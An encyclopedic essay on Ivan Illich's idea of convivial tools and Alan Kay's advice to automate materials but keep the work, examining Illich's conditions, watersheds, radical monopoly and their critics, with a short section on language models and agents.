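# Conviviality as a design principle for computers and AI

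## Illich, Kay and the computers of the 1970s

Conviviality, as a standard for judging computers, comes from Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a Catholic priest who became one of the best-known social critics of the 1970s. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich called a tool convivial when anyone can easily use it, as much or as little as they like and for a purpose they choose, without any obligation to use it. He used "tool" to mean any rationally designed means to an end, from a hammer to a telephone network or a school system. In 1977 the American computer scientist Alan Kay, in a magazine article about small computers, advised people who would soon be programming their own to automate the materials of their work and keep the work for themselves.

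Illich was thinking mainly of schools, hospitals and transport, while Kay was thinking of a notebook-sized computer that a child could own. Both judged a machine by what it leaves its user able to do. That test matters more with artificial intelligence, because a program can now often do a whole task that a person once had to carry out step by step.

### Ivan Illich

Illich grew up in Vienna, the son of a civil engineer from Dalmatia and a mother of Jewish ancestry. The Nazis expelled him from his school in 1941, according to *Ivan Illich on deschooling, conviviality, and systems*, a biographical essay on the education website infed. He finished school in Florence, studied theology and philosophy in Rome, became a priest there in 1950 or 1951 (accounts differ) and took a doctorate at Salzburg. He first served in a New York parish with many Puerto Rican families, then moved to Puerto Rico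 in 1956 as vice-rector of its Catholic university. He lost that job in 1960 after opposing a bishop who had forbidden Catholics to vote for the island's governor.

By then Illich was also training North American missionaries for Latin America. He hoped that some would refuse their assignments once they had learned what they were being sent to do, and that the rest would arrive "a little bit less unprepared". The training centre settled in Cuernavaca, Mexico, where it became the Center for Intercultural Documentation, or CIDOC, and grew into a meeting place for critics of economic development. The Church hierarchy took offence. According to Cayley's *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him* (2021), Rome subjected Illich to a formal inquisition in 1968 and put a ban on CIDOC the following year. Illich then withdrew from Church service. He gave up a priest's duties but never renounced the priesthood, though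 writers often call him a former priest. CIDOC went on without the Church until 1976.

The books that made Illich famous came out of those years in Cuernavaca, and they began with schools. In Puerto Rico, he and his colleague Everett Reimer had noticed that after the island's decade as a showcase for development, the poorer half of its pupils still had only a one-in-three chance of finishing the five compulsory years. The children who dropped out had learned to treat schooling as the measure of success, and so blamed their low position on their own lack of it. In *Deschooling Society* (1971), Illich argued that compulsory schools taught people to mistake schooling for the learning it was supposed to provide. He later made related arguments about transport in *Energy and Equity* and about medicine in *Medical Nemesis*.

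Illich made his general argument in *Tools for Conviviality*. He asked how far an institution or technology can grow before it defeats its own purpose, and what a modern society would look like if growth stopped short of that point. He held that every such enterprise has a natural scale, and that growing past it first frustrates the purpose the enterprise was designed for and then threatens society. Transferring ownership between individuals, corporations and the state would not help, in his view, because the damage came from the scale and mode of production.

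Illich did not oppose science or machines as such. He argued that people can apply the same discovery in two opposite ways. One concentrates power and turns people into accessories of bureaucracies or machines, while the other widens each person's competence, control and initiative. He also admitted that much was missing from his theory. He wrote that the scales still had to be identified, and he called the book a progress report on conversations held at CIDOC in the summer of 1972.

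Illich knew that "convivial" would cause trouble because in English it suggests cheerful drinking. He kept the word partly because the discussion had started in Spanish, with the Spanish cognate, and he applied it to tools rather than people in the hope of avoiding confusion. He meant something closer to *eutrapelia*, a term for graceful playfulness that he took from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. He also took from Aquinas the related idea of austerity, a virtue that rules out only those pleasures that get in the way of personal relations.

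Illich thanked the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm and the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster as two of the strongest influences on the book, but the deepest source of his thinking was the history of the Church. He told Cayley in 1988 that a friend was right to describe all his work as an attempt to do theology in a new way. He believed that modern schools, hospitals and courts descended from a Church that had turned charity from a personal act into a planned service. He could therefore treat a hospital and a machine as the same kind of object, a means designed for a good end that had begun to manage the people it served.

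### Alan Kay and the shared computer

When Kay started programming, around 1961, almost nobody outside a large institution had touched a computer. The machines filled rooms, were extremely expensive and needed trained staff. Users usually handed in a job and came back later for the result, an arrangement called batch processing. Wesley Clark, who designed one of the first small computers, recalled that students and teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw a very large IBM machine in a sealed computation centre, "the computer not as a tool, but as a demigod". *Notes on the Dynabook* (Nielsen, 2015) contrasts this picture of computing with Kay's proposals to show how different they were.

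In the 1960s, time-sharing let more people use computers by splitting the capacity of one large machine among many users. Kay's *Microelectronics and the Personal Computer* (1977) compares it to the time when libraries chained up their printed books, so that more people could read them but nobody could take them home. Small computers for hobbyists were just coming on sale when the article appeared, but for most people a computer was still a machine owned by an employer, bank or university and run by specialists.

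Kay learned to program in the US Air Force, took a degree in mathematics and worked as a professional jazz guitarist. In 1966 he became a graduate student at the University of Utah, at a time when the Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US defence department, was funding experiments in interactive computing. In *The Early History of Smalltalk*, a memoir from the early 1990s, he recalls reading Gordon Moore's prediction that chips would keep getting denser and cheaper, and realising in 1967 that a room-sized computer would one day sit on a desk. There were then at most a few thousand large institutional machines in the world. If there were going to be millions of personal ones, no programmer could foresee what each owner would need, and owners would have to do much of the shaping themselves.

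A year later Kay visited the mathematician Seymour Papert and colleagues, who were teaching schoolchildren to program in a simple language called LOGO. Until then he had followed other researchers in thinking of the computer as a vehicle for the mind, but the children led him to think of it as a medium, like writing. He reasoned that a vehicle can wait until a person is old enough for driving lessons, whereas a medium has to extend into childhood. Soon afterwards he built a cardboard model of a notebook computer, which he named the Dynabook, and poured lead pellets into it to find out how heavy it could be.

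Kay joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California in 1971, a year after it opened, and became head of its Learning Research Group. The notebook could not yet be built, so the group worked with a machine that fitted into a desk and wrote a programming system for it called Smalltalk. Over four years it invited some 250 children, aged six to fifteen, and 50 adults to try successive versions. Kay credited the children with helping to find the rule about materials and work, which he called an ethic. The rule came from watching people make things, and the article reports no experiment comparing children who automated their drawing with children who did not.

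In *What is a Dynabook?*, a retrospective essay of 2013, Kay describes his intellectual debts, starting with J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist at the defence agency who wanted networked computers to amplify the intellect. Douglas Engelbart, who built an early system for working together on screens, gave him the ambition to make groups of people more capable. He took from the educators Maria Montessori and Jerome Bruner, and from Papert, the view that children learn by acting inside a rich environment. The idea most relevant here came from Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist: a tool matters less for what it can do than for what people become by growing fluent in it. Kay also recalled the politics of the time, including the Vietnam War, the National Guard's shooting of students, and the old Roman question of who will guard the guardians, which he called central to the 1960s.

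### Whether Kay drew on Illich

Nothing in the texts suggests that Illich or Kay had read the other, although both criticized expert control and they wrote four years apart. Kay's 1977 article never mentions Illich. Its bibliography has three entries: a book by Bruner on the theory of instruction, lectures by Papert and Marvin Minsky on artificial intelligence, and *Personal Dynamic Media* (1977), a paper on the notebook computer by Kay and his colleague Adele Goldberg. Such a short magazine bibliography proves little by itself. Kay's later writing is better evidence, because there he set out to repair his omissions. In his 2013 essay, he regrets that his first paper on the Dynabook, from 1972, left out McLuhan's ideas about media and the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a counterculture guide to books and equipment, but he does not list Illich among the omissions.

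Historians have also explained Kay's work without drawing on Illich. Maxwell's *Tracing the Dynabook* (2006), a doctoral thesis on the fate of the project, lists thirty works that Kay wrote or co-wrote and none by Illich. The long acknowledgments in *Tools for Conviviality* include none of the people Kay credits for his ideas. There is no known passage in which Kay discusses Illich.

Illich and Kay could still have shared readers and a similar outlook. Kay remembered that in 1971, when Xerox asked him to choose the first books for the research centre's library, he took the librarian to the shop run by the *Whole Earth Catalog*, whose motto was "Access to Tools", and bought all the hundreds of titles it listed. *Tools for Conviviality* came out two years later, but Illich was already filling lecture halls in 1971, and Kay may well have known his name. It is safest to assume that their ideas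 arose separately, in circles that distrusted the same institutions.

Illich wanted society to set limits on its tools, whereas Kay offered guidance to individual computer users and set no limit on how powerful the computer should become. They also differed on education. Illich warned in 1973 that new devices for mass education, then on the verge of replacing schools, were "ethically less tolerable" than the schools themselves, because they would condition people more effectively. Kay hoped that the personal computer would become one of society's main means of passing on knowledge, but doubted that its availability alone would transform education. He pointed out that public libraries were open to millions of uneducated people who did not use them.

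### Language models, chatbots and agents

In 1977 Kay thought that computers able to handle ordinary language were many years away, because nobody understood how people use their experience to make sense of ambiguous speech. Engineers eventually built such computers without that understanding, using language models, which are programs that learn from a very large quantity of text. The makers of a language model run the text through the program and keep adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They do not write down rules of grammar or facts about the world. Further training favours answers that people find useful. The finished program takes a question and produces a reply one piece at a time.

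A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. Someone types a request, the model replies, and the person decides what to do with the reply. An agent is an AI system that is given a goal and carries out the steps towards it itself. It is usually a language model connected to software that lets it open web pages, edit files and run programs. The model specifies a step, the software executes it, and the model uses the result to choose the next step, until the job is finished or the agent gets stuck. If a sports club wants a booking page on its website, a chatbot can explain how to make one and supply code for somebody to install, whereas an agent can write the code, install it, test it and fix any faults while the club secretary does something else.

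At the end of 2026, the strongest AI agents often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and several can split a larger project. They make errors, and someone still has to judge whether the result is what was wanted. Other AI systems turn a one-sentence description into a finished picture or song.

Kay's advice therefore applies to far more situations than it did when he gave it. His example of automating too much was the player piano, which performs the music while its owner listens. In 1977 few activities could be automated this way. Anyone who wanted a drawing or a program had to make it or find someone who would, and the limits of computers mostly determined how much to automate. Designers and users of AI systems now have to decide this themselves for each task. Illich's concern is also relevant again, because most people can use the strongest models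 only through the few companies that run them, on terms those companies set.

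## What makes a tool convivial

Illich defined conviviality as a way of living with other people, and then asked which tools make it possible. His shortest definition is "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence". He contrasted it with responding to demands from other people or from an artificial environment. His example of its absence was prison. He wrote that prisoners in rich countries often have more goods and services than their own families, but have no say in how those things are made and cannot decide what to do with them.

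The interdependence in this definition is easy to overlook, because Illich also wrote a good deal about autonomy. Cayley points out in *Illich as Revolutionary* that the word "autonomous" can sound misleadingly individualistic. Illich thought that packaged goods and services rob whole communities, as well as individuals, of their purposes.

Illich wanted limits on tools to protect three values: survival, justice, and work that people define for themselves. Securing one does not secure the others. People can survive in prison, and a society can distribute industrial goods fairly while its members remain equally enslaved by their tools. A school system that treats every pupil fairly can therefore still fall short of his standard.

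### The conditions

Illich's test for a convivial tool is a short paragraph in *Tools for Conviviality* that lists seven conditions. He wrote that tools foster conviviality "to the extent" that they meet these conditions, so a tool can be more or less convivial.

Anybody should be able to use the tool easily, though Illich accepted that they may first need to learn how. He called the alphabet and the printing press almost ideally convivial because nearly everyone can learn to use them, and he described modern contraceptives as suitable for any prudent person with some training. Where convivial tools prevail, he wrote, an onlooker can understand what a goldsmith is doing, although the skill takes a long apprenticeship. He objected to tools that shut ordinary people out, such as cars that nobody can repair with simple pliers and screwdrivers.

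People should also be able to use the tool as often or as seldom as they want, for a purpose they choose. Illich had already used the telephone to explain both points in *Deschooling Society*. Callers pick it up when they have something to say and hang up when they have said it. The telephone company cannot control what they say, even when they are planning adultery or murder, and Illich counted this lack of control as a merit. Manipulative institutions, by contrast, spend heavily on convincing people that they cannot live without the product.

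One person's use of a convivial tool should not prevent another from using it equally. Illich based this condition on his view of justice, in which only other people's equal liberty may limit a person's own. He used speed as an example. In the 1930s any Mexican peasant could ride on horseback beside President Lázaro Cárdenas, whereas only a modern governor's personal staff can join him in his private helicopter.

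People should not need a certificate to use a convivial tool. Illich described a seventeen-year-old friend who had treated some 130 fellow pupils for venereal disease and retested all of them six weeks later. She was put on trial for this, and the judge acquitted her on a technicality after an expert compared her results with those of the US Health Service. Illich believed that laypeople could diagnose and treat most curable illnesses, which is a large claim to base on such cases.

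The existence of a convivial tool should not oblige anyone to use it. Compulsory schooling breaks this condition, but an obligation can also arise without a law. Employers may reject applicants without diplomas, or a city may grow so that nobody can get around without a car, which Illich called a radical monopoly.

Finally, the tool should allow users to express their meaning in action. Illich thought most people do not feel at home in a house unless their own labour accounts for a good part of its value. He reported that self-built homes fell from 32 per cent of one-family housing in Massachusetts in 1945 to 11 per cent in 1970, although the tools and materials for self-building had improved. He blamed unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets for the decline.

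Carl Mitcham (1991), in an essay on Illich's book that is also called *Tools for Conviviality*, reports a shorter version of the test by the philosopher Anthony Weston. In Weston's version, a tool is convivial if people can choose it freely, if it actively expresses personal life and if no professional elite monopolises it. This leaves out equal use. A fast private car could pass Weston's version but would fail Illich's, because each driver takes road space and safety from people who travel more slowly.

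### Hand tools, power tools and the jet pilot

Illich also sorted tools by the source of their energy. A hand tool adapts the energy of the human body to a task. It may serve many purposes, like a hammer or a pocket knife, or only one, like a spindle or a pedal-driven sewing machine. A power tool draws at least part of its energy from outside the body. When a farmer ploughs with oxen, people and animals pool their strength, and Illich thought that power saws and motorised pulleys amplified human effort in the same way.

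Illich gave the jet aircraft as a contrasting example. The energy the pilot spends on steering is a negligible fraction of the engines' power, and the pilot follows data that a computer has processed. Illich called the pilot a "mere operator" and wrote that "the machine needs him for lack of a better computer", unless he is there only because a union insists.

Two changes have taken place in the jet. The energy comes from elsewhere, and so does much of the guidance. Mitcham separates them in a scale that extends Illich's distinction:

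| Type of device | Source of energy | Source of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | The individual user | The individual user |
| Premodern machines | Groups of people, animals, wind or water | Individual people |
| Modern machines | Steam and other forces under technical control | Individual people, with mechanical controls that other people command |
| Cybernetic devices | Electricity | Electronic controls |

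Mitcham also explains why the loss of bodily contact matters. A woodsman who swings a dull axe feels the blow rebound and hears a thud instead of a crack, and so knows at once that the blade needs sharpening. The operator of a large machine has no such evidence and must rely on gauges that someone else designed.

Illich connected tools with three kinds of activity, which he called work, labour and operation. Work is independent and imaginative, and the person doing it decides how to organise it. A peasant who arranges the day around plants, hungry animals and unpredictable weather is working in this sense. Kay used the word in a similar way, for an activity a person wants to do. Labour is effort at someone else's command, like that of a slave on the same land. Operation is serving the requirements of a machine or a system. Illich described a factory hand who had to dip a heavy tyre into hot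 sulphur whenever the machine required it. He also put most truck drivers and schoolteachers in this group, because the highway or the school system largely determines what they do.

He added an economic test that separates labour, which an employer can buy by the hour, from work, an activity that nobody can buy, although the worker can sell its products. People get the right to operate a machine only after they have consumed the required schooling and passed the exams. A jet pilot's job is skilled and prestigious, but by this test it is further from convivial work than weaving on a loom.

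### How Illich judged his own cases

The telephone was Illich's main example of an institution that is convivial by its structure. Anyone with a coin could call anyone else and say anything. Officials could listen in, but they could not decide what people said. Illich accepted that a telephone system carries only certain kinds of message and needs central administration even in a single district. He did not think the cost of a call disqualified it, because the charges were small and the company could reduce them without changing the nature of the system. When computers kept the lines busy and crowded out conversation, he blamed the company for misusing its licence.

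Illich also considered the mails and a typical Mexican market convivial. Postage is cheap, and a person who cannot write can dictate a letter to a relative or send a recorded tape. The mails need little technology but a lot of organisation, while the market runs mostly on custom. Because his examples differ so much in their engineering, he concluded that whether a tool is convivial or manipulative does not, in principle, depend on its level of technology.

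The dentist's drill is a harder case. Illich listed it as a hand tool, and hand tools usually lend themselves to convivial use, but the law lets only licensed people use it. He held that such a restriction no more changes the nature of a tool than murder changes the nature of a knife. This is hard to reconcile with his definition of tools, which includes rules. By that definition a licensing law is also a tool, and by his conditions a manipulative one. The most sensible reading is that the drill is convivial but the arrangement of drill, licence and profession is not.

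All seven conditions concern people who use the tool or might want to, and none mentions the patient. Illich did address the danger of quacks. He argued that this danger mattered less as professionals did more damage, and that lifelong familiarity with a remedy's dangers best prepares people to accept or refuse it. This argument has some force for common medicines that people take themselves. It is a poor argument for drilling other people's teeth, because a mistake is permanent and the patient bears it.

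Television fails more clearly, because a few programmers and speakers decide what everyone else may see. But Illich did not rule it out, as long as the structure of society did not turn everybody into "a compulsory voyeur". Elsewhere in the book, he suggested that the resources used to send a colour picture of one performer to millions of viewers would be better used to give many people free access to the records of their choice.

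### A bicycle and a search engine

The bicycle does well on almost every condition. A cyclist travels three or four times as fast as a walker on about a fifth of the energy, can go wherever a road or path leads, and needs no licence. Eighteen bicycles fit into the parking space of one car, so riders hardly get in each other's way. Most people learn to ride quickly and can do some of their own repairs. A bicycle offers less scope for expression than a pencil, although the rider still chooses the route and destination.

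Some people cannot ride a bicycle because of age or disability, so "anybody" has to mean nearly anybody, as it does for the alphabet. The bicycle's merits also depend on its surroundings. An easy and harmless tool becomes dangerous on a road full of fast cars. Illich recognised this when he described a whole bicycle system, with suitable roads and repair stations, as a hand tool.

A search engine such as Google's seems at first as convivial as the telephone. Anyone who can type a few words can use it for any purpose, at any hour, without a certificate and usually without paying. One person's search does not hold up another's. Users decide what to ask, just as telephone users decide what to say, so it seems convivial for the same reason.

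A telephone network connects callers to the number they dialled, whereas a search company decides which of many millions of pages appear at the top and sells advertising space beside them. Users cannot inspect the ranking or, for the most part, alter it. Illich described something similar in libraries. He thought that a library at its best was the prototype of a convivial tool, but the reference librarian had come to stand between readers and shelves, and by 1973 a computer was replacing the librarian. A search engine also stands between readers and the material, although it opens up far more than any reader could find by walking along shelves.

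Search engines meet the condition about obligation unevenly. People who search can usually stop, although many jobs and courses would become very difficult without search. People who publish on the web have less choice, because a page that ranks badly has few readers, and many publishers write to suit the ranking. On balance, a search engine meets the conditions of access and choice of purpose but does worse on expression and on freedom from its designers' decisions. A chatbot that composes the answer itself does even worse on the last two.

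### Where the conditions conflict

Some of these mixed results arise because the conditions can conflict with each other. Ease, for example, can conflict with understanding and expression. Illich remarked that city dwellers know how to operate a telephone or a television, but its workings are hidden from them, so they learn little from using it. Mitcham notes that "user-friendly" interfaces don't change this. The alphabet, by contrast, takes children years to master, but then they can write anything. The seven conditions give no way to rank a tool that is easy on the first day against one that offers more after a year.

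Using a tool as much as one likes can also conflict with equal use by others, so "as often as desired" does not mean without limit. In *Deschooling Society*, Illich accepted that convivial institutions need rules for this reason. Towns, for example, have to keep pavements clear, limit the industrial use of drinking water and confine ball games to part of the park. He thought these rules differ in kind from those of manipulative institutions, because they restrain use to keep access open, whereas a school attendance law makes unwilling people take part.

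The hardest conflict concerns obligation. Illich called birth-control devices a paradigm for modern convivial tools because they are cheap, put science into ordinary hands and suit different beliefs. Nobody should be obliged to use a convivial tool, but he also believed that humanity had about ten years to make effective contraception universal, and wrote that some devices work only if every adult uses them. He rejected compulsion and hoped that people would adopt contraception freely once they saw the need and had tools they controlled. He did not explain what a society should do if people saw the need and still declined.

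Illich was more open about the tension between sharing goods and sharing control. Large, centralised production may supply more people, but small-scale tools give them more say. He thought it a mistake to cut the distribution of industrial goods to the bare survival level for the sake of participation, and he expected communities to settle the matter differently, according to their history, politics and resources.

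### A balance of tools

Illich wanted a balance between tools that create the demands they satisfy and tools that help people pursue their own goals. He explicitly rejected treating the conditions for conviviality as a test that allows only good tools. A convivial society could have schools if it did not deny privileges to people who dropped out, and fast trains between cities if they did not impose the same speed on every other route. Illich expected some communities to accept less creativity in exchange for greater affluence, and he did not expect people to generate all their electricity in the back yard.

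In harsher passages of the book, Illich called some tools destructive no matter who owns them, including networks of multilane highways, strip mines and compulsory school systems. He also wrote that certain power tools are inevitably manipulative and that a just society must eliminate them. These passages fit with the rest if he meant tools that by their nature deprive other people of the freedom to do without them. A society can't balance such tools against others, as it can balance television against the telephone, because they leave no room for alternatives. But Illich never made that distinction so clearly, and a reader who starts with the harsher passages could fairly take him for a prohibitionist.

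Illich offered the conditions as guidelines for a continuing political process, "not as a set of prescriptions which can be mechanically applied", and he did not want experts to decide. Cayley adds that Illich did not specify a point at which a society reaches balance. People would disagree about speed limits or tolerable inequality, but Cayley thinks that agreeing on balance as the goal gives them a criterion for judging. That seems optimistic, because two people can both want balance and still disagree about television, and nothing in the book would settle the argument.

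*Exploring design to environment methods though grassroots initiatives* (2021) describes two later attempts to make the idea easier to apply. Voinea's, from 2017, uses six criteria, including flexibility, transparency and creativity, grouped under personal autonomy and social cohesion. Vetter's is a matrix for assessing technologies. Computing researchers often use the simple contrast between convivial and industrial tools. *Convivial Fabrication* (2026), a paper on computational tools for craft, places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum. A checklist helps designers compare two products, but it cannot measure the balance Illich cared about, because that depends on all the tools a society uses and on what people can still do without each of them.

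### Mitcham's two objections

Mitcham admires the book but finds two weaknesses in it. One is Illich's claim that conviviality does not depend on the level of technology, which Mitcham thinks the rest of the analysis contradicts. If hand tools take both energy and guidance from their user, and machines take over more and more of each, then traditional tools must be more convivial than modern machines. Illich gave him grounds for this by writing that most tools of his day did not allow convivial use and that most power tools favoured central control.

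The best reply starts from the words "In principle", which Mitcham leaves out when he quotes the disputed sentence. Illich could consistently believe both that advanced technology need not be manipulative and that industry had made most of it so. His examples support this. He wanted people who build their own houses to have power drills and mechanised pushcarts. He praised the tape recorder, the camera and the copying machine because they let people communicate without professionals. He even argued that nobody in an earlier age could have designed the tools for a convivial and efficient society, because before the steel axe, the pump and the bicycle, a convivial life for some required the servitude of others.

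None of the seven conditions concerns energy, either. Mitcham himself suggests that electric kitchen appliances and personal computers may have given individuals back some of the control that steam-driven industry took away. His objection is still useful as a warning. Powerful machines usually cost more and need more specialists to run them, so they will fail the conditions on access and equal use more often than simple tools.

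Mitcham's other objection is that Illich's notion of a tool is too broad. By putting hammers, factories, school curricula and marriage laws into one category, Illich obscured how differently each becomes convivial or manipulative. Mitcham argues that whether a machine is convivial depends on its energy and its controls, while for an institution it depends on the number of people who deal with each other and the shape of the bureaucracy. He notes that the American pragmatist John Dewey had used the idea of a tool just as broadly.

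Cayley explains that Illich preferred "tools" to "technology" because "technology" suggests an overwhelming whole that nobody can change, whereas people can imagine replacing their tools one at a time. The broad word also allowed Illich to hold services to the same standard as goods, which was the point of his work on schools and medicine. His examples depend on this breadth too. A telephone is a handset, a network and a scale of charges, and anyone who examined only the handset would miss most of what makes it convivial. Similarly, requiring a licence to use a drill makes it less convivial, even though the drill itself is unchanged.

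Mitcham is still right that judging different things by one standard does not mean one explanation fits them all. It makes sense to ask whether people can refuse a hammer or a school, or use it for their own ends, but the reasons behind the answers will differ. Illich later doubted the idea of a tool too, for another reason. The distinction between hand tools and power tools doesn't help much with software. A word processor and a search engine can run on the same computer and use the same power supply, and the important difference between them is how much of the result the user decides.

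## When a useful tool becomes compulsory

The seven conditions are tests of a tool as it stands, including whether anybody is obliged to use it. Illich also wanted to explain how a tool that people once chose turns into one they cannot avoid. He thought that successful tools tend to pass two turning points, which he called watersheds. After the first, a tool plainly helps people, but after the second, its further growth does more harm than good.

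### The two watersheds

Illich used medicine as his main example and dated its first watershed to about 1913, when a patient with one of the standard diseases began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. Doctors could now measure their results. Insulin let diabetics treat themselves, quinine controlled malaria, and people learned how soap, clean water and diet affected their health. Illich accepted these gains as real but credited most of the fall in death rates to better sanitation and farming.

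Institutions then grew around the success. Doctors came to define which conditions counted as diseases, and the public learned to demand treatment for them. Illich found it paradoxical that the profession insisted on longer training as its tools became simpler.

Mothers, aunts and other relatives had looked after people who were pregnant, ill or dying. As the medical profession expanded, it pushed them out, and demand for its services then rose faster than it could meet it. People could no longer declare themselves ill, because society accepted the claim only with a doctor's certificate.

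Further growth then worked against health. Illich dated the second watershed to the mid-1950s, when it became clear that medicine was creating diseases of its own, including drug-resistant infections and genetic damage from X-rays during pregnancy. He used the economic idea of marginal utility, the benefit that one more unit of something brings. As medicine approached the second watershed, each addition did less good than the one before, and after it, each addition brought more suffering to more people.

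Illich said that his argument did not depend on the exact years, and he found the same pattern in schools, transport and social work. He thought that institutions that have grown too far usually respond to poor results with more of what caused them: "The cure for bad management is more management." But he believed that a society could reverse the process, and he cited official reports from Shanghai, which he took at face value. In 1968 the medical college there admitted that its doctors served a minority in the cities and ignored five million peasants. It later reported that a million laypeople had become competent health workers after short courses, while keeping their ordinary jobs.

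### How fast a car really goes

Illich (1973), in *Energy and Equity*, applied the argument to transport and put numbers to it. He estimated that a typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. These included the hours he spent driving, sitting in traffic, parking and looking for the car afterwards. They also included the hours he worked to pay for the car itself, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. In return he travelled 7,500 miles:

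7,500 miles ÷ 1,600 hours = about 4.7 miles per hour

That is a brisk walking pace. The 1,600 hours come to nearly four and a half hours a day, more than a quarter of a person's waking time. Illich wrote that in countries without a transport industry, people walked wherever they wanted to go and spent only 3 to 8 per cent of their time doing so.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the car than it looks. Somebody who walks at four miles per hour for eight per cent of their waking time, or about 470 hours a year, covers about 1,900 miles. The driver goes four times as far. Illich therefore also had to claim that most of the extra miles are of little use to the driver, because vehicles have created the distances. Ambulances, for example, let clinics move further away than a parent could carry a sick child, and doctors stopped visiting people at home. If a clinic moves from one mile away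 to ten, the drive there may take as long as the walk used to.

The figure of 1,600 hours also looks too high. Illich did not break it down, but driving 7,500 miles at 25 miles per hour takes 300 hours. Allowing another 300 for parking, traffic jams and other delays leaves 1,000 hours of work to pay for the car. American factory workers earned about four dollars an hour in 1973, so the typical man would have been spending about $4,000 a year on his car, roughly the price of a new one.

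Even if the driver spends 800 hours on the car instead of 1,600, its true speed is only 9.4 miles per hour, about that of an unhurried cyclist. It exceeds 15 miles per hour only if the total is below 500 hours. Illich's claim that the car was hardly faster than walking is doubtful, but he was right that its speed on the road greatly overstates the time it saves.

Illich chose 15 miles per hour as the speed above which vehicles take more of a society's time than they save. He argued that fast travellers take time from slower ones. In Bombay, a few car owners could reach the provincial capital in a morning, but their cars held up thousands of bicycles and pedicabs. He admitted that there was little research on how vehicles affected people's use of time. Elsewhere he put the threshold at four to six times walking speed, or roughly 12 to 24 miles per hour. He thought that reasoning and experiment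 could establish this rough range, but that each community had to set its own limit through politics.

### Radical monopoly

In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls the supply of a product. Illich's example was Coca-Cola, which could dominate the soft-drink market in Nicaragua by being the only maker to advertise with modern means. A thirsty person there might find only one brand of cola but could still drink water or beer.

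In a radical monopoly, one kind of product becomes the only practical way to meet a need, whoever makes it. Cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles, where they had made it nearly impossible to get around on foot or by bicycle. Breaking up the car companies would have given drivers more choice without helping anyone who wanted to walk. Illich argued that even if public transport were free and fast, and the president had to queue like everyone else, all its passengers would be equally dependent on it.

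A radical monopoly can form without a law or a conspiracy. In Mexico, families had traditionally organised the wake, the funeral and the dinner themselves, with help only from a gravedigger and a priest. When funeral homes opened in the major cities, they struggled to find clients until they gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the coffin, the church service and embalming. Legislators were only starting to make these services compulsory when Illich wrote. In some South American countries, schools, employers and public offices turned away people without shoes. Illich thought officials did this because they saw bare feet as a sign of indifference to progress, not because they had plotted with the shoe industry.

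A radical monopoly is difficult to escape because individuals have little reason to act alone. "Many more people are against cars than are against driving them", Illich wrote. Each driver's contribution to the traffic seems insignificant, and a city full of roads offers few other ways to travel. He thought consumer protection could make matters worse, because safer cars and wider roads increase a society's dependence on cars. He gave no general test for when a radical monopoly becomes intolerable, and said people could decide this only by taking part in decisions about what should not be produced.

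### The six threats

Radical monopoly is one of six threats that Illich expected from tools that had passed the second watershed. Each upsets a different balance.

| Threat | The balance it upsets | Illich's example |
|---|---|---|
| Biological degradation | Between people and their natural environment | Smog settled over Mexico City within a couple of years |
| Radical monopoly | Between what people do for themselves and what they must obtain ready-made | Cars practically rule out walking in Los Angeles |
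| Overprogramming | Between what people learn by living and what others train them to do | Accountants have to retrain for each generation of computers |
| Polarization | Between the power of a few and the power of everybody else | On a Guatemalan building site, only the engineer has air conditioning |
| Obsolescence | Between change and tradition | Ford stops supplying spare parts for its 1955 model |
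| Frustration | Between what people put in and what they get back | Faster commuter transport takes up more of people's time |

Illich thought that frustration could set in while a tool was still too small to cause the other five kinds of damage. He wrote that a tool has "an optimal, a tolerable, and a negative range".

Illich distinguished between what people learn from their own activities and each other and what they learn through deliberate training. Children learn their mother tongue in the first way, and some pupils learn mathematics in the second. He thought both kinds of knowledge could grow together up to a point. Overprogramming begins when tools become so specialised that people need instruction to cope with ordinary life. Venezuela and Brazil, for example, moved people out of shanty towns and into tower blocks, where social workers had to teach them not to keep pigs on eleventh-floor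 balconies or grow beans in the bath. The new tenants also lost the chance to learn about materials by building their own homes. Illich believed that overprogramming also helps to hide radical monopolies, because people who know mainly what they have been taught find it hard to imagine another way of doing things.

In *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, Quinton and Stefani apply the first five threats to digital technology. They argue that computers hold a radical monopoly on handling information, because people now turn to them for every problem of that kind. They say it is an open question where the limits should lie.

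### How well the argument holds up

Medicine is a poor example of the second watershed. Life expectancy at birth in the United States was just under 70 years in 1955 and about 79 in 2024. The country licensed its first polio vaccine in 1955, the year Illich picked for the watershed, and its age-adjusted death rate from heart disease has since fallen by more than two-thirds. Illich defined the approach to the second watershed partly by the physical well-being of the largest number of people, and by that standard he was wrong about the 1950s.

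Illich was right that medicine causes some illness, and drug resistance has become a serious problem. But he needed to show that the harm outweighs the good. Mitcham suggested in 1991 that more than half of modern medicine's effort might go into problems that medicine had created. Even if he was right, patients might still be better off. Someone whose life is saved by heart attack treatment, for example, may need years of further care, which adds to medicine's workload.

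Illich also gave no formula for finding the second watershed. He wrote that society has no quantitative standard for adding up illusion, loneliness, social control and prolonged suffering. This is a fair point, but it leaves the location of the second watershed as open to dispute as the right balance of tools.

Illich's account of how tools become compulsory is stronger and doesn't depend on the second watershed. A tool can become almost impossible to avoid and still do more good than harm, as electricity probably has. He treated compulsion and net harm as parts of one process, but they need separate evidence. He was also right to compare a tool's output with the purpose it was meant to serve. Miles travelled are a poor measure of whether people can reach what they need, and the number of treatments is a poor measure of health.

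In *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, Cleaver makes a different objection from a Marxist standpoint. He agrees with much of Illich's criticism of industry but thinks Illich fails to explain how industrial tools came to dominate. Cleaver argues that employers introduced machines to control workers. He points out that people have also had to work for others with simple tools, as sharecroppers in the American South did after the Civil War. This explains workplaces well, because somebody gives the orders there. It explains less about the car, which most drivers bought for themselves and which still made walking harder for everybody else.

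### Compulsory AI at work

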